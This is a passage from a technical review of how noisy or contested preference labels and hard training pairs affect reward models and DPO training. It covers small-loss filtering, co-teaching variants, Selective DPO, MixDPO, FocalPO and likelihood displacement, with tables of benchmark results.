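On MNIST, the best results came from discarding more examples than were mislabelled. With half the labels wrong, accuracy was 91.3% when 50% of each batch was dropped, 98.6% at 62.5%, and 79.4% at 75%. Dropping 62.5% must have left out at least a quarter of the correctly labelled images, yet accuracy was higher than at 50%, probably because handwritten digits are so repetitive. A dataset with many rare cases would lose more from discarding correct examples.

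### When does a low loss mean a correct label?

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, derive conditions that justify small-loss selection. They assume that every example has one true label and that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. With unlimited data, the best network then gives each label the probability with which it occurs for the example's true class. Of two examples labelled "cat", one correctly and one by mistake, the correct one has the lower loss as long as a cat is more likely than any other animal to be labelled "cat".

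A real network only approximates the best one. Their second theorem says that the ordering survives if every predicted probability is within ε of its optimum, where

ε < ½ × (share of cats labelled "cat" − share of the other class labelled "cat")

For ten classes, the limit is 22 percentage points with 50% symmetric noise but only 5 with 45% pair noise. For preference labels with a flip rate η, the limit is (1 − 2η)/2, and the ROPO theorem gives the same limit if everyone agrees about every pair.

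In experiments on CIFAR-10, Gui and colleagues found that wrong labels could have lower losses than correct ones once the flip probability reached 50%. Losses also weren't comparable between classes, and the loss on a single example fluctuated a lot between epochs, so they averaged each example's loss over training and selected examples separately within each class. With 40% noise concentrated in similar-looking classes, 95.0% of the labels they selected were correct, compared with 90.6% for co-teaching. Preference pairs don't have classes, but losses on safety prompts may not be comparable with losses on coding prompts either, so a single cut-off could remove far more of one kind than the other.

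#### Errors that depend on the example

Gui and colleagues leave instance-dependent noise, where the chance of an error varies from example to example, to future work. Their argument can be extended to preference pairs, though. Suppose each pair has a right answer but its own error rate. The best model then gives these losses:

| Kind of pair | Share of labels that are wrong | Loss on a correct label | Loss on a wrong label |
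|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Close | 45% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Shared misconception | 70% | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Small-loss selection can still work under instance-dependent noise, because each wrong label has a higher loss than each correct one as long as every error rate is below one half. But on the close pairs, an error of just over 5 points in the model's probability reverses this order. On the pairs with a shared misconception, such as the question about February 1900, the order is reversed even for the best model, so a filter would remove the correct labels and keep the wrong ones.

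Models also make mistakes. In the earlier example, 10% of the labels are wrong, the model is 80% accurate, and both kinds of mistake fall mostly on close pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs, a filter that drops every pair where the model contradicts the label removes 68 of the 100 wrong labels. It also removes 168 of the 900 correct ones, about 144 of them on close pairs. The noise rate falls from 10% to about 4%, but the filter discards every correctly labelled pair the model got wrong.

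### A controlled comparison of hard and mislabelled images

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, measured how much of each kind a filter removes. They started from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, and gave each class one of five levels of hardness and one of five levels of noise. Each of the 25 combinations had eight classes. They made classes hard in three ways, using a separate dataset for each:

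- **Imbalance:** each step in hardness halves the number of images, so the hardest classes have a sixteenth as many as the easiest.
- **Diversity:** all classes have the same number of images, but the easier ones consist increasingly of rotated, flipped or otherwise altered copies. In the hardest classes, every image is different.
- **Closeness to the boundary:** small changes to the pixels move an image towards the point where a strong classifier would assign it to another class, without crossing that point.

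At the five noise levels, a label had a 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of being replaced at random.

Loss rose and confidence fell both when classes became harder and when they became noisier. Five other measures from earlier work, including the loss summed over training, also moved in the same direction in both cases. These measures therefore cannot be used to distinguish a wrong label from a hard image.

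Unlike the other measures, the distance to the centroid increased with noise but not with hardness. A network's last layer of features represents each image as a list of numbers, and the centroid of a class is the average of these lists over all images with that label. Forouzesh and Thiran measured each image's distance from the centroid of its labelled class when the network reached 50% training accuracy. Their explanation for this difference between noise and hardness is that the network gradually brings the hard images of a class together, while a mislabelled image still looks unlike the others.

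They then built filters from these measures. The first filter in the table drops the half of the data with the highest final loss. The others use a Gaussian mixture to cluster examples by their values. The last filter combines the centroid distance with how often the network predicted the example's label during training. "Hard images kept" refers to correctly labelled images from the hardest classes, and the last column gives the accuracy of a new network trained on the filtered data.

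| Source of hardness | Filter | Data dropped | Wrong labels removed | Hard images kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Final loss, top half | 50% | 69% | 3% | 25.8% |
| Imbalance | Final loss, mixture | 6% | 10% | 57% | 31.1% |
| Imbalance | Summed loss, mixture | 17% | 52% | 12% | 30.3% |
| Imbalance | Centroid and accuracy | 17% | 46% | 61% | 34.9% |
| Diversity | Final loss, top half | 50% | 73% | 38% | 42.7% |
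| Diversity | Final loss, mixture | 18% | 34% | 66% | 42.9% |
| Diversity | Summed loss, mixture | 21% | 63% | 69% | 45.6% |
| Diversity | Centroid and accuracy | 22% | 43% | 68% | 45.4% |
| Boundary | Final loss, top half | 50% | 82% | 46% | 43.3% |
| Boundary | Final loss, mixture | 5% | 22% | 79% | 44.9% |
| Boundary | Summed loss, mixture | 30% | 97% | 70% | 50.7% |
| Boundary | Centroid and accuracy | 16% | 68% | 77% | 49.8% |

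The 3% figure is partly due to a crude cut-off, because the filter dropped half the data when only 20% of the labels were wrong. But the summed-loss filter dropped 17% of the imbalanced data and still kept only 12% of the hard images, while dropping the same amount at random would have kept 83%. Loss-based filters are therefore especially likely to discard rare kinds of example. Where the hard images were diverse or close to the boundary, the summed-loss filter gave slightly higher test accuracy than the centroid method and removed many more wrong labels.

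On CIFAR-10N, a dataset with about 9% real human labelling errors, the centroid method reached 89.9%, compared with 86.2% for the summed loss. On Animal-10N, which also has real errors, the two were almost equal, at 83.1% and 82.8%.

#### Why the centroid distance does not carry over

The centroid works because images with the same label have something in common. Preference labels don't group responses this way. The preferred responses in a dataset include recipes, code and refusals, and a response that wins one comparison might lose another. The average of their features would not represent anything in particular.

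One could instead take the difference d between the features of the preferred response and those of the other, and measure how far it lies from the average difference c. The squared distance is

|d|² − 2 d·c + |c|²

Reversing the label changes d to −d, which changes only the middle term. If c points roughly in the direction the reward model uses to score responses, d·c is roughly proportional to the model margin. The new measure would then largely repeat the information in the loss and, like the loss, would not distinguish an error from a minority preference.

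### Tests on preference labels

#### Robot preferences

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) adapts co-teaching to train simulated robots. Each label marks one of two short clips of behaviour as better, and a reward model learned from these labels guides the robot's training. TREND uses three reward models. The first selects pairs for the second, the second for the third and the third for the first, each passing on the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss. The robot also learns from one to three expert demonstrations.

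The labels came from the task's true reward, with 20%, 30% or 40% of them flipped. On a button-pressing task with 40% of labels flipped, the standard method failed completely. The ring of reward models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. On a hammer task, letting each model select its own pairs worked better than no filter but worse than the ring.

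With 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the labels the models trained on were correct. At that accuracy, keeping 60 of every 100 pairs discards about 28 of the 40 wrong labels and 12 of the 60 correct ones.

Huang, Levy and colleagues also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that compared images from the clips. On the drawer-opening task, 36.4% of these labels were wrong, without any being deliberately flipped. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for a method that used a demonstration but no filter. This is evidence that the approach can handle real errors. However, Gemini could give no preference when two clips looked too similar, which removed many of the closest pairs. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong and TREND performed poorly. There were also no contested pairs, because the true reward determined which clip was better.

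#### Language model preferences

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language with a method called Collaborative Reward Modeling. Two reward models select low-loss pairs for each other, dropping a fixed 20% of each batch, or 30% when 40% of labels have been flipped. At the start of each epoch, the method also sorts the data so that pairs with large margins come first. This is meant to keep the two models at a similar level before they reach the difficult pairs.

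The team divided the pairs in HH-RLHF into three groups by their losses during training. "Robust" pairs had low losses, "non-robust" pairs had high losses, and "ambiguous" pairs had fluctuating losses and nearly random predictions. The team then trained reward models on each group, used those reward models to train language models, and had GPT-4 judge the language models' answers.

| Data for the reward model | Helpfulness: wins–losses | Harmlessness: wins–losses |
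|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs | 41%–22% | 64%–18% |
| All pairs | 32%–25% | 40%–21% |
| Non-robust pairs | 20%–30% | 34%–20% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 25%–47% | 23%–18% |

Zhang, Jing and colleagues treat both the non-robust and the ambiguous pairs as noise, but when they read the ambiguous pairs, they found many whose responses people would struggle to tell apart. Such pairs may teach a model little on their own even if they aren't mislabelled. The table therefore suggests that robust pairs will give better results on average, but it doesn't show that the rest are errors.

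The main experiments trained models with 3 billion parameters on three datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of test comparisons.

| Training data | Flipped labels | Ordinary reward model | Collaborative Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
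| UltraFeedback | 20% | 70.2% | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Skywork | 0% | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| Skywork | 20% | 69.4% | 78.8% |
| Skywork | 40% | 60.6% | 69.4% |

On Skywork, a carefully curated dataset, the gain rises from 2 points with no labels flipped to 9 with 20% flipped, as expected if the method is removing flipped labels. On HH-RLHF, the gain is about 10 points with or without flips. The team attributes this to errors in the original data, but the method may also benefit from dropping contested pairs or from learning easy pairs first. On test pairs from HH-RLHF itself, with 40% of the training labels flipped, the method gained only 1 point.

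Without the sorting step, the method is close to co-teaching, and its RewardBench accuracy was 2.1 to 2.6 points lower. A single reward model that filtered by its own loss did worst of the variants. The team also built a DPO version, in which two language models select pairs for each other. Against ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it won 34% of comparisons and lost 28% without flips, and won 51% and lost 14% with 40% flipped. The rest were ties.

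#### A comparison of many methods

Pan and colleagues compared co-teaching with more than a dozen other methods and with their own, SelectiveRM. They used ratings of single responses rather than preference pairs, labelled each response as above or below the average, and flipped some of the training labels. A small network then predicted the label from the fixed features of an existing reward model. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test labels, so lower is better.

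| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching reduced the error by only 3% to 8%, possibly because every method, including ordinary training, stopped when results no longer improved. Stopping early already prevents much of the memorisation that co-teaching was designed to avoid.

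SelectiveRM matches the observed labels to the model's predictions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The distance is larger if the label and the prediction differ, or if they belong to responses with dissimilar text. The method leaves a set share of the data unmatched and does not train on it, so it tends to exclude labels that conflict with the predictions for similar responses. It worked best when this share was close to the noise rate. When Pan and colleagues removed text similarity from the distance, at least 84% of the improvement remained on each dataset, so most of the benefit came from leaving labels out.

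Training a 7-billion-parameter language model with SelectiveRM raised its score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.727 to 0.745. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail if the noise resembles a systematic pattern. A minority of annotators with consistent tastes would produce such a pattern.

### Why random flips are a poor model of disagreement

Apart from the Gemini labels and the runs on unaltered data, these tests all use flips that the researchers added. Removing a random flip loses nothing because it is unrelated to the text, but a minority preference often depends on what the text says. In the earlier example, annotators preferred the longer answer in 100 of 1,000 pairs because those users had asked for detail. A model first learns that short answers usually win, which gives the 100 pairs a high loss. Small-loss selection then drops them before the model can learn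 the exception.

Filtering distorts what the model learns even when the text gives no clue to how a pair will be labelled. Suppose 700 of 1,000 similar pairs are labelled for the shorter answer and 300 for the longer one, and nobody has made a mistake. The best prediction is that 70% of people prefer the shorter answer. Dropping the 200 pairs with the highest loss leaves 700 labels against 100, which raises the best prediction to 87.5%. Dropping 300 leaves only labels for the shorter answer.

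This could not be seen in the accuracy figures reported for Collaborative Reward Modeling. On new pairs with the same 70/30 split, the unfiltered model and the model trained after dropping 200 pairs both choose the shorter answer every time, so both are 70% accurate. Their average loss differs, at 0.61 for the unfiltered model and 0.72 for the filtered one.

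## What happened when language models were trained with more or less weight on hard pairs?

Several teams have trained language models with less weight on hard pairs, or without them, and scores on chat benchmarks usually rose. When one team gave misranked pairs extra weight, scores fell. The reason is less clear. Some of the hardest pairs look mislabelled, but others are labelled correctly and seem to help models with arithmetic. DPO can also damage a model when the two responses in a pair are very similar, even if the label is right.

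### FocalPO: more or less weight on misranked pairs

Liu and colleagues compared three losses, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label:

- Extra weight on misranked pairs: −(1 − p)^γ log p, with γ = 1
- Plain DPO: −log p
- FocalPO: −p^γ log p, with γ = 0.05

Differentiating the FocalPO loss with respect to the margin gives the gradient factor

p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

| Model margin m | Extra weight on misranked pairs | Plain DPO | FocalPO |
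|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| −2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| +2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| +4 | 0.0006 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The weight FocalPO gives a pair follows a bell curve as the margin varies. Liu and colleagues place the peak close to a margin of zero, but with γ = 0.05 their formula peaks at about −2.2. FocalPO therefore gives a pair with a margin of −4 more weight than one with a margin of zero, where the model is undecided. It never gives a pair more weight than DPO does, so it favours correctly ranked pairs only by reducing their weight less than that of incorrectly ranked pairs.

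The team trained a Mistral model on preferences labelled by GPT-4 and a Llama model on preferences labelled by a reward model called ArmoRM. They tested both models on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
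|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | DPO | 47.5% | 48.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | FocalPO | 49.8% | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-Base (7B) | DPO | 18.6% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-Base (7B) | FocalPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 17.1% |

FocalPO scored higher in every comparison, but most of the gains are about 2 points or less, and a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The exception is the 6.5-point gain for Llama.

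In a separate comparison, a loss that gives misranked pairs extra weight did worse than plain DPO, and FocalPO did better. However, the first loss changed DPO's weighting far more than FocalPO did. DPO gives a pair at −2 seven times the weight of a pair at +2. FocalPO lowers that ratio to six, while the loss that emphasises misranked pairs raises it to 36. This large increase did harm, but a small one might not have, such as the increase to about eight that the same loss would have produced with γ = 0.05.

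Using γ = 1 for both losses would not have worked either. The FocalPO loss would then decrease as p drops below 0.37, so training would push badly misranked pairs further in the wrong direction.

### How often does DPO correct a wrong ranking?

Liu and colleagues motivate FocalPO partly with evidence that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs despite the weight it gives them. The evidence comes from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), in which Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama-2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

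"Misranked" has a different meaning here. Chen and colleagues count a pair as correctly ranked if the trained model is more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one. The DPO margin measures change from the reference model, so it starts at zero even if the reference model is far more likely to write the rejected response.

The two measures are linked by a simple condition. Let c be the log of how many times likelier the reference model is to write the worse response than the preferred one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its margin reaches βc, which means a DPO loss of at most

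−log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the margin must reach +2 before the ranking changes. At that margin the loss is 0.13 and the gradient factor is 0.12, so DPO has already largely stopped updating on the pair. With c = 40, the margin must reach +4, where the gradient factor is only 0.02.

This makes the finding a weak argument for FocalPO. FocalPO's weights depend on the DPO margin, which can be positive even when the model is still more likely to write the worse response. DPO gives such pairs too little weight late in training, and FocalPO leaves that weight almost unchanged.

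Contested pairs can keep their original ranking even under perfect training. If a share α of annotators prefers one response, the best DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds of writing that response rather than the other by

(α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a 90/10 split in preferences multiplies the odds of the model writing the majority's choice over the other response by about 3.5 billion, but a 60/40 split multiplies them by only 58. If the reference model was 100 times more likely to write the response that 40% prefer, the best DPO model will still be more likely to write that response.

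Correcting more rankings does not always improve a model. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but that win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suspect that widening the margins too much damages abilities the model learned in pretraining. Some of the HH-RLHF pairs that a model still misranks probably have wrong labels, and the model is better off not learning those.

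### Selective DPO: dropping the pairs with the highest held-out loss

Gao, Li and colleagues dropped hard pairs from training. They started with four models fine-tuned on example conversations: Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained each on UltraFeedback and on the Argilla dataset, which has only about 7,000 pairs but is more carefully curated. They kept the half of UltraFeedback's pairs with the lowest held-out loss, and the lowest 60% of Argilla's.

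On both datasets, all four models did better when trained on the easier pairs than on the full data. Sorting the easier pairs from easy to hard gave about the same results as shuffling them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hardest pairs.

The table shows results for two of the models trained on UltraFeedback. In the "corrected labels" rows, the team used ArmoRM to find and flip labels that looked wrong. GSM8K is a test of school-level maths.

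| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO, corrected labels | 13.1% | 15.4% | 10.9% | – |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, corrected labels | 15.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% | – |
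| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% | 48.8% |

Gao, Li and colleagues report a gain of 9–16 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled gains are 12 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama. They acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers. They also took the DPO scores from another paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method, which may account for some of the difference.

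#### Are the dropped pairs mislabelled?

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs hurt mainly because they exceed the model's capacity, rather than because their labels are wrong. To test this, they sorted the Argilla pairs by held-out loss and flipped the labels on the hardest 40%. Mistral's performance on these pairs still declined.

Flipping all the labels in the hardest 40% of pairs reduces the number of errors only if more than half of those labels were wrong, which would mean that at least 20% of the whole dataset was mislabelled. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. The test therefore makes it unlikely that most of these labels are wrong, but it cannot exclude a substantial minority of errors. It also treats the hardest 40% as one group. In the Fudan experiments on HH-RLHF described earlier, flipping helped in the two tenths of the data with the lowest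 margins, and this test could have missed a similar concentration of errors.

The corrected labels are better evidence, because ArmoRM flipped only the labels it classified as wrong. Correction gained less than 1 point on every measure, while dropping hard pairs gained 7 to 16 points on AlpacaEval 2. If label errors were the main problem, correction should have recovered more of that gain, unless ArmoRM missed most of the errors.

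The team also looked at individual pairs. Around the 60th percentile of held-out loss, where performance begins to decline, the labels in their examples are correct but the tasks are hard. One task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another is to translate Japanese into Filipino. They describe the pairs at the very top of the range as "likely mislabeled", overly complex or unlike the rest of the data. In one of these, the task is only to punctuate a short phrase. The preferred response does so and then adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the rejected response only punctuates the phrase. The three examples from each level of difficulty are only illustrative, but they suggest that the hard half of the data contains both errors and difficult, correctly labelled pairs.

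The maths scores support this. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 30.4% under DPO to 14.5% under Selective DPO, but was 28.6% when the team kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%. Some of the fall was due to formatting, because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Gao, Li and colleagues also attribute it to the loss of maths examples, which are common among the hard pairs. Llama's score fell by 6 points, Qwen's by 2 and Gemma's by 1.

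#### Larger models can use more of the data

To test the role of model capacity, the team trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, adding pairs from easy to hard. They then fitted a curve to the results to estimate what share of the data gave the best performance.

| Model size | Best share of the data |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion parameters | 71% |
| 14 billion parameters | 81% |

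The 14-billion-parameter model could use pairs that harmed the smallest one, which is hard to explain if all those pairs were mislabelled. But the trend doesn't show that errors are rare among the pairs that remain too hard. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and a trainer drops every pair on which the model contradicts the label. By the earlier calculation, a model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would keep 74% of the data, and one that ranks 95% correctly would keep 86%. The share of data kept rises with accuracy even though the number of wrong labels stays the same.

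#### How much harm could label errors do?

The experiments of Gao, Alon and Metzler described earlier give a rough idea of how much errors alone lower the win rate. As long as noise stayed below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. If 30% of the labels in the hardest 40% of the Argilla data were wrong, or 12% of all the labels, removing those errors might raise the win rate by up to about 10 points. That is close to the gains from Selective DPO, although the two win rates are not directly comparable, because Gao, Alon and Metzler compared a model of 770 million parameters with its own starting point, whereas AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent.

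DPO still improved that small model when 45% of labels were wrong. At 50%, where labels carry no information, training made the model worse than before. Dropping a group of pairs can therefore help even if half of its labels are right. Stronger regularisation did not work as well as removing bad pairs. A larger β generally did not reduce the harm from noise, and more dropout made results worse.

### MixDPO: imitating the preferred response

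Pang and colleagues instead measured hardness by rating gap. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

They then asked whether pairs with small gaps could still be useful under a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. It then switches to ordinary fine-tuning on the other 7,387 pairs, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response without using the rejected one. GPT-4.1 judged the results, so the scores are not comparable with those in the previous tables.

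| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 4.7% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 5.5% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-7B | MixDPO | 6.7% | 7.7% | 10.2% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, but with Llama it scored about 4 points below DPO on Arena-Hard. It was also sensitive to the cut-off, the rating gap below which it used imitation. With a cut-off of 1.0, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%, below plain DPO. With a cut-off of 1.5, it fell to 3.8%, about the same as before training. Imitation helped only on a small set of pairs with the closest ratings.

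The results in the same table partly replicate those of Selective DPO. With Llama, Selective DPO's raw win rate was again far above DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower than DPO's for both models. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. The benefit of dropping high-loss pairs therefore depends on the starting model and on whether the win rate is controlled for length.

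Label noise could explain why imitation works where DPO fails. When two responses have nearly equal ratings, the label may be close to random. DPO then trains the model to favour one response over another that is just as good. Imitation teaches it to write one of two good answers, so a wrong label does little harm. Pang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that DPO itself goes wrong on such pairs.

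### Likelihood displacement

DPO trains a model to widen the difference between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. This difference can widen while both log probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls faster. The probability lost by the preferred response must then go to some other response, which may be worse. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

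In experiments that trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, the probability of the preferred answer fell. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely.

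The explanation lies in how a language model chooses words. It has a vector for each word, and a word's probability depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of

(vector of the preferred word) − (vector of the rejected word)

If the two words are similar, their vectors largely cancel. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word and may match a word of opposite meaning better.

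For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

The score is computed from H⁺, the sum of the model's internal states over the preferred response, and H⁻, the same sum over the other response. Models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, though in the groups with the lowest scores it rose.

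#### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

The team then tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, a judge model marked which were refusals, and refusals counted as better than compliance. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them.

DPO made the models refuse less often, the opposite of what was intended. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Label errors cannot easily explain this, because a mislabelled pair of refusals still favours a refusal, and choosing the preferred refusal at random led to similar results. Training only on pairs with two refusals also lowered refusal rates.

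Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by length-adjusted CHES score, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates on these prompts. Adding a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates by less.

#### Does displacement explain the harm from small rating gaps?

A correctly labeled pair can still do harm through displacement, but the evidence that displacement explains the MixDPO results is weak. Pang and colleagues tried four remedies for displacement on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. Three changed the loss and had length-controlled win rates of 4.3% to 4.6%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO. The fourth dropped the 10% of pairs with the highest CHES scores and reached 8.1%. None beat plain DPO, though at least one should have if displacement were the main problem.

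Responses with close ratings may still differ in wording. Pang and colleagues compared rating gaps with the distance between the responses in a text-embedding model and found that responses with close ratings tended to be further apart. This is only indirect evidence, because Razin and colleagues found that simpler similarity measures did not predict displacement. They also point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there.

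Pang and colleagues also trained on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings, so the labels carried almost no information. For Llama, the length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%. For Mistral, it rose from 2.4% to between 3.3% and 4.2%. Noise and displacement should both make training on such pairs harmful, so Mistral's gain fits neither explanation well.

### How much depends on judge models?

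In most of these experiments, models supplied the training labels, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 or ArmoRM scored the results. If the labelling models and the judges are both biased towards long or enthusiastic answers, labels that go against this bias will tend to have high loss. Dropping those labels makes the training data more consistent with the judges' bias and raises the score, whether or not users would prefer the result.

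*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check using the human labels in HH-RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on the dataset, dropped the pairs with the smallest absolute margins, trained a new reward model on the rest and used that for reinforcement learning. Unlike a loss cut-off, this filter does not single out minority labels.

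GPT-4 then compared the language models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The team tried several filter sizes, and the table gives the best result for each method.

| Model and training | All pairs | Random subset | Largest absolute margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
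| Llama-2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

Dropping pairs with small margins helped in all four cases, so the benefit does not depend on labels from a judge model. Results also varied for other reasons, as the differences between the first two columns show. For example, Mistral scored 4.5 points higher when trained on a random subset than on all the data.

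GPT-4 still did the final scoring, which seems to matter because Lin, Lu and colleagues found that the filtered reward models predicted held-out human labels only about as accurately as models trained on random subsets. The filtered models did give more confident scores, which may have made reinforcement learning more effective.

None of the general chat benchmarks measures whether a model reflects people's values. Razin and colleagues counted refusals, and Lin, Lu and colleagues scored harmlessness separately, finding that filtering raised the score by 3.5 to 16 points in the reinforcement learning runs. Both measures treat one kind of answer as correct, so they cannot show how training affects people who prefer another. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen experiments, the best share of the data to keep was still rising at that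 size, so a cut-off chosen for a 7-billion-parameter model could discard pairs that a much larger model would learn from.

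## When has emphasis on hard pairs helped?

Emphasizing hard examples has improved results in mathematics and in tasks involving images, where an answer key or the way the pair was built usually determines which response is right. Most of the gains are modest. There is also a statistical argument that close pairs are the most informative to label, but it supports collecting new labels on them, not giving existing labels more weight.

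### Mathematics questions the model often fails

Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, measure how hard a question is by having the model answer it 16 times and checking the answers against a key. If C answers are correct and E are wrong, the question's weight in their experiments is

w = 1 + E/16 if C = 0, and w = 1 + E/(16C) otherwise

| Correct answers out of 16 | Weight |
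|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.06 |
| 15 | 1.00 |

The preferred response is one of the model's own correct solutions, and the rejected one gives a wrong answer the model often produced. If the model never solves the question, the dataset's solution becomes the preferred response. Questions the model always gets right are excluded.

A label can be wrong here only if the key is wrong or the program misreads an answer. If the key were wrong, a model that solved the question correctly all 16 times would score 0 out of 16, and the pair teaching the key's mistake would get the maximum weight. The method is safe because keys are usually right, not because of how it sets the weights.

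Ma and colleagues added the weights to four preference losses, including DPO, and trained three models with each. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose in eight of the 12 comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in two. The average gain was 0.6 points. The highest score, from Qwen2-7B with DPO, rose from 55.8% to 57.6%, or nine more problems solved. That gain is smaller than the standard error of a single score near 56% on 500 problems, which is about 2.2 points. Overall, the results lean towards a small benefit.

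The approach worked less well with Llama-3-8B, which often produced no correct solution. The preferred response then had to come from the dataset, and Ma and colleagues found that such solutions were worse to train on than the model's own, probably because their style differs. The questions with the highest weights therefore had the least suitable preferred responses.

### Vision-language models

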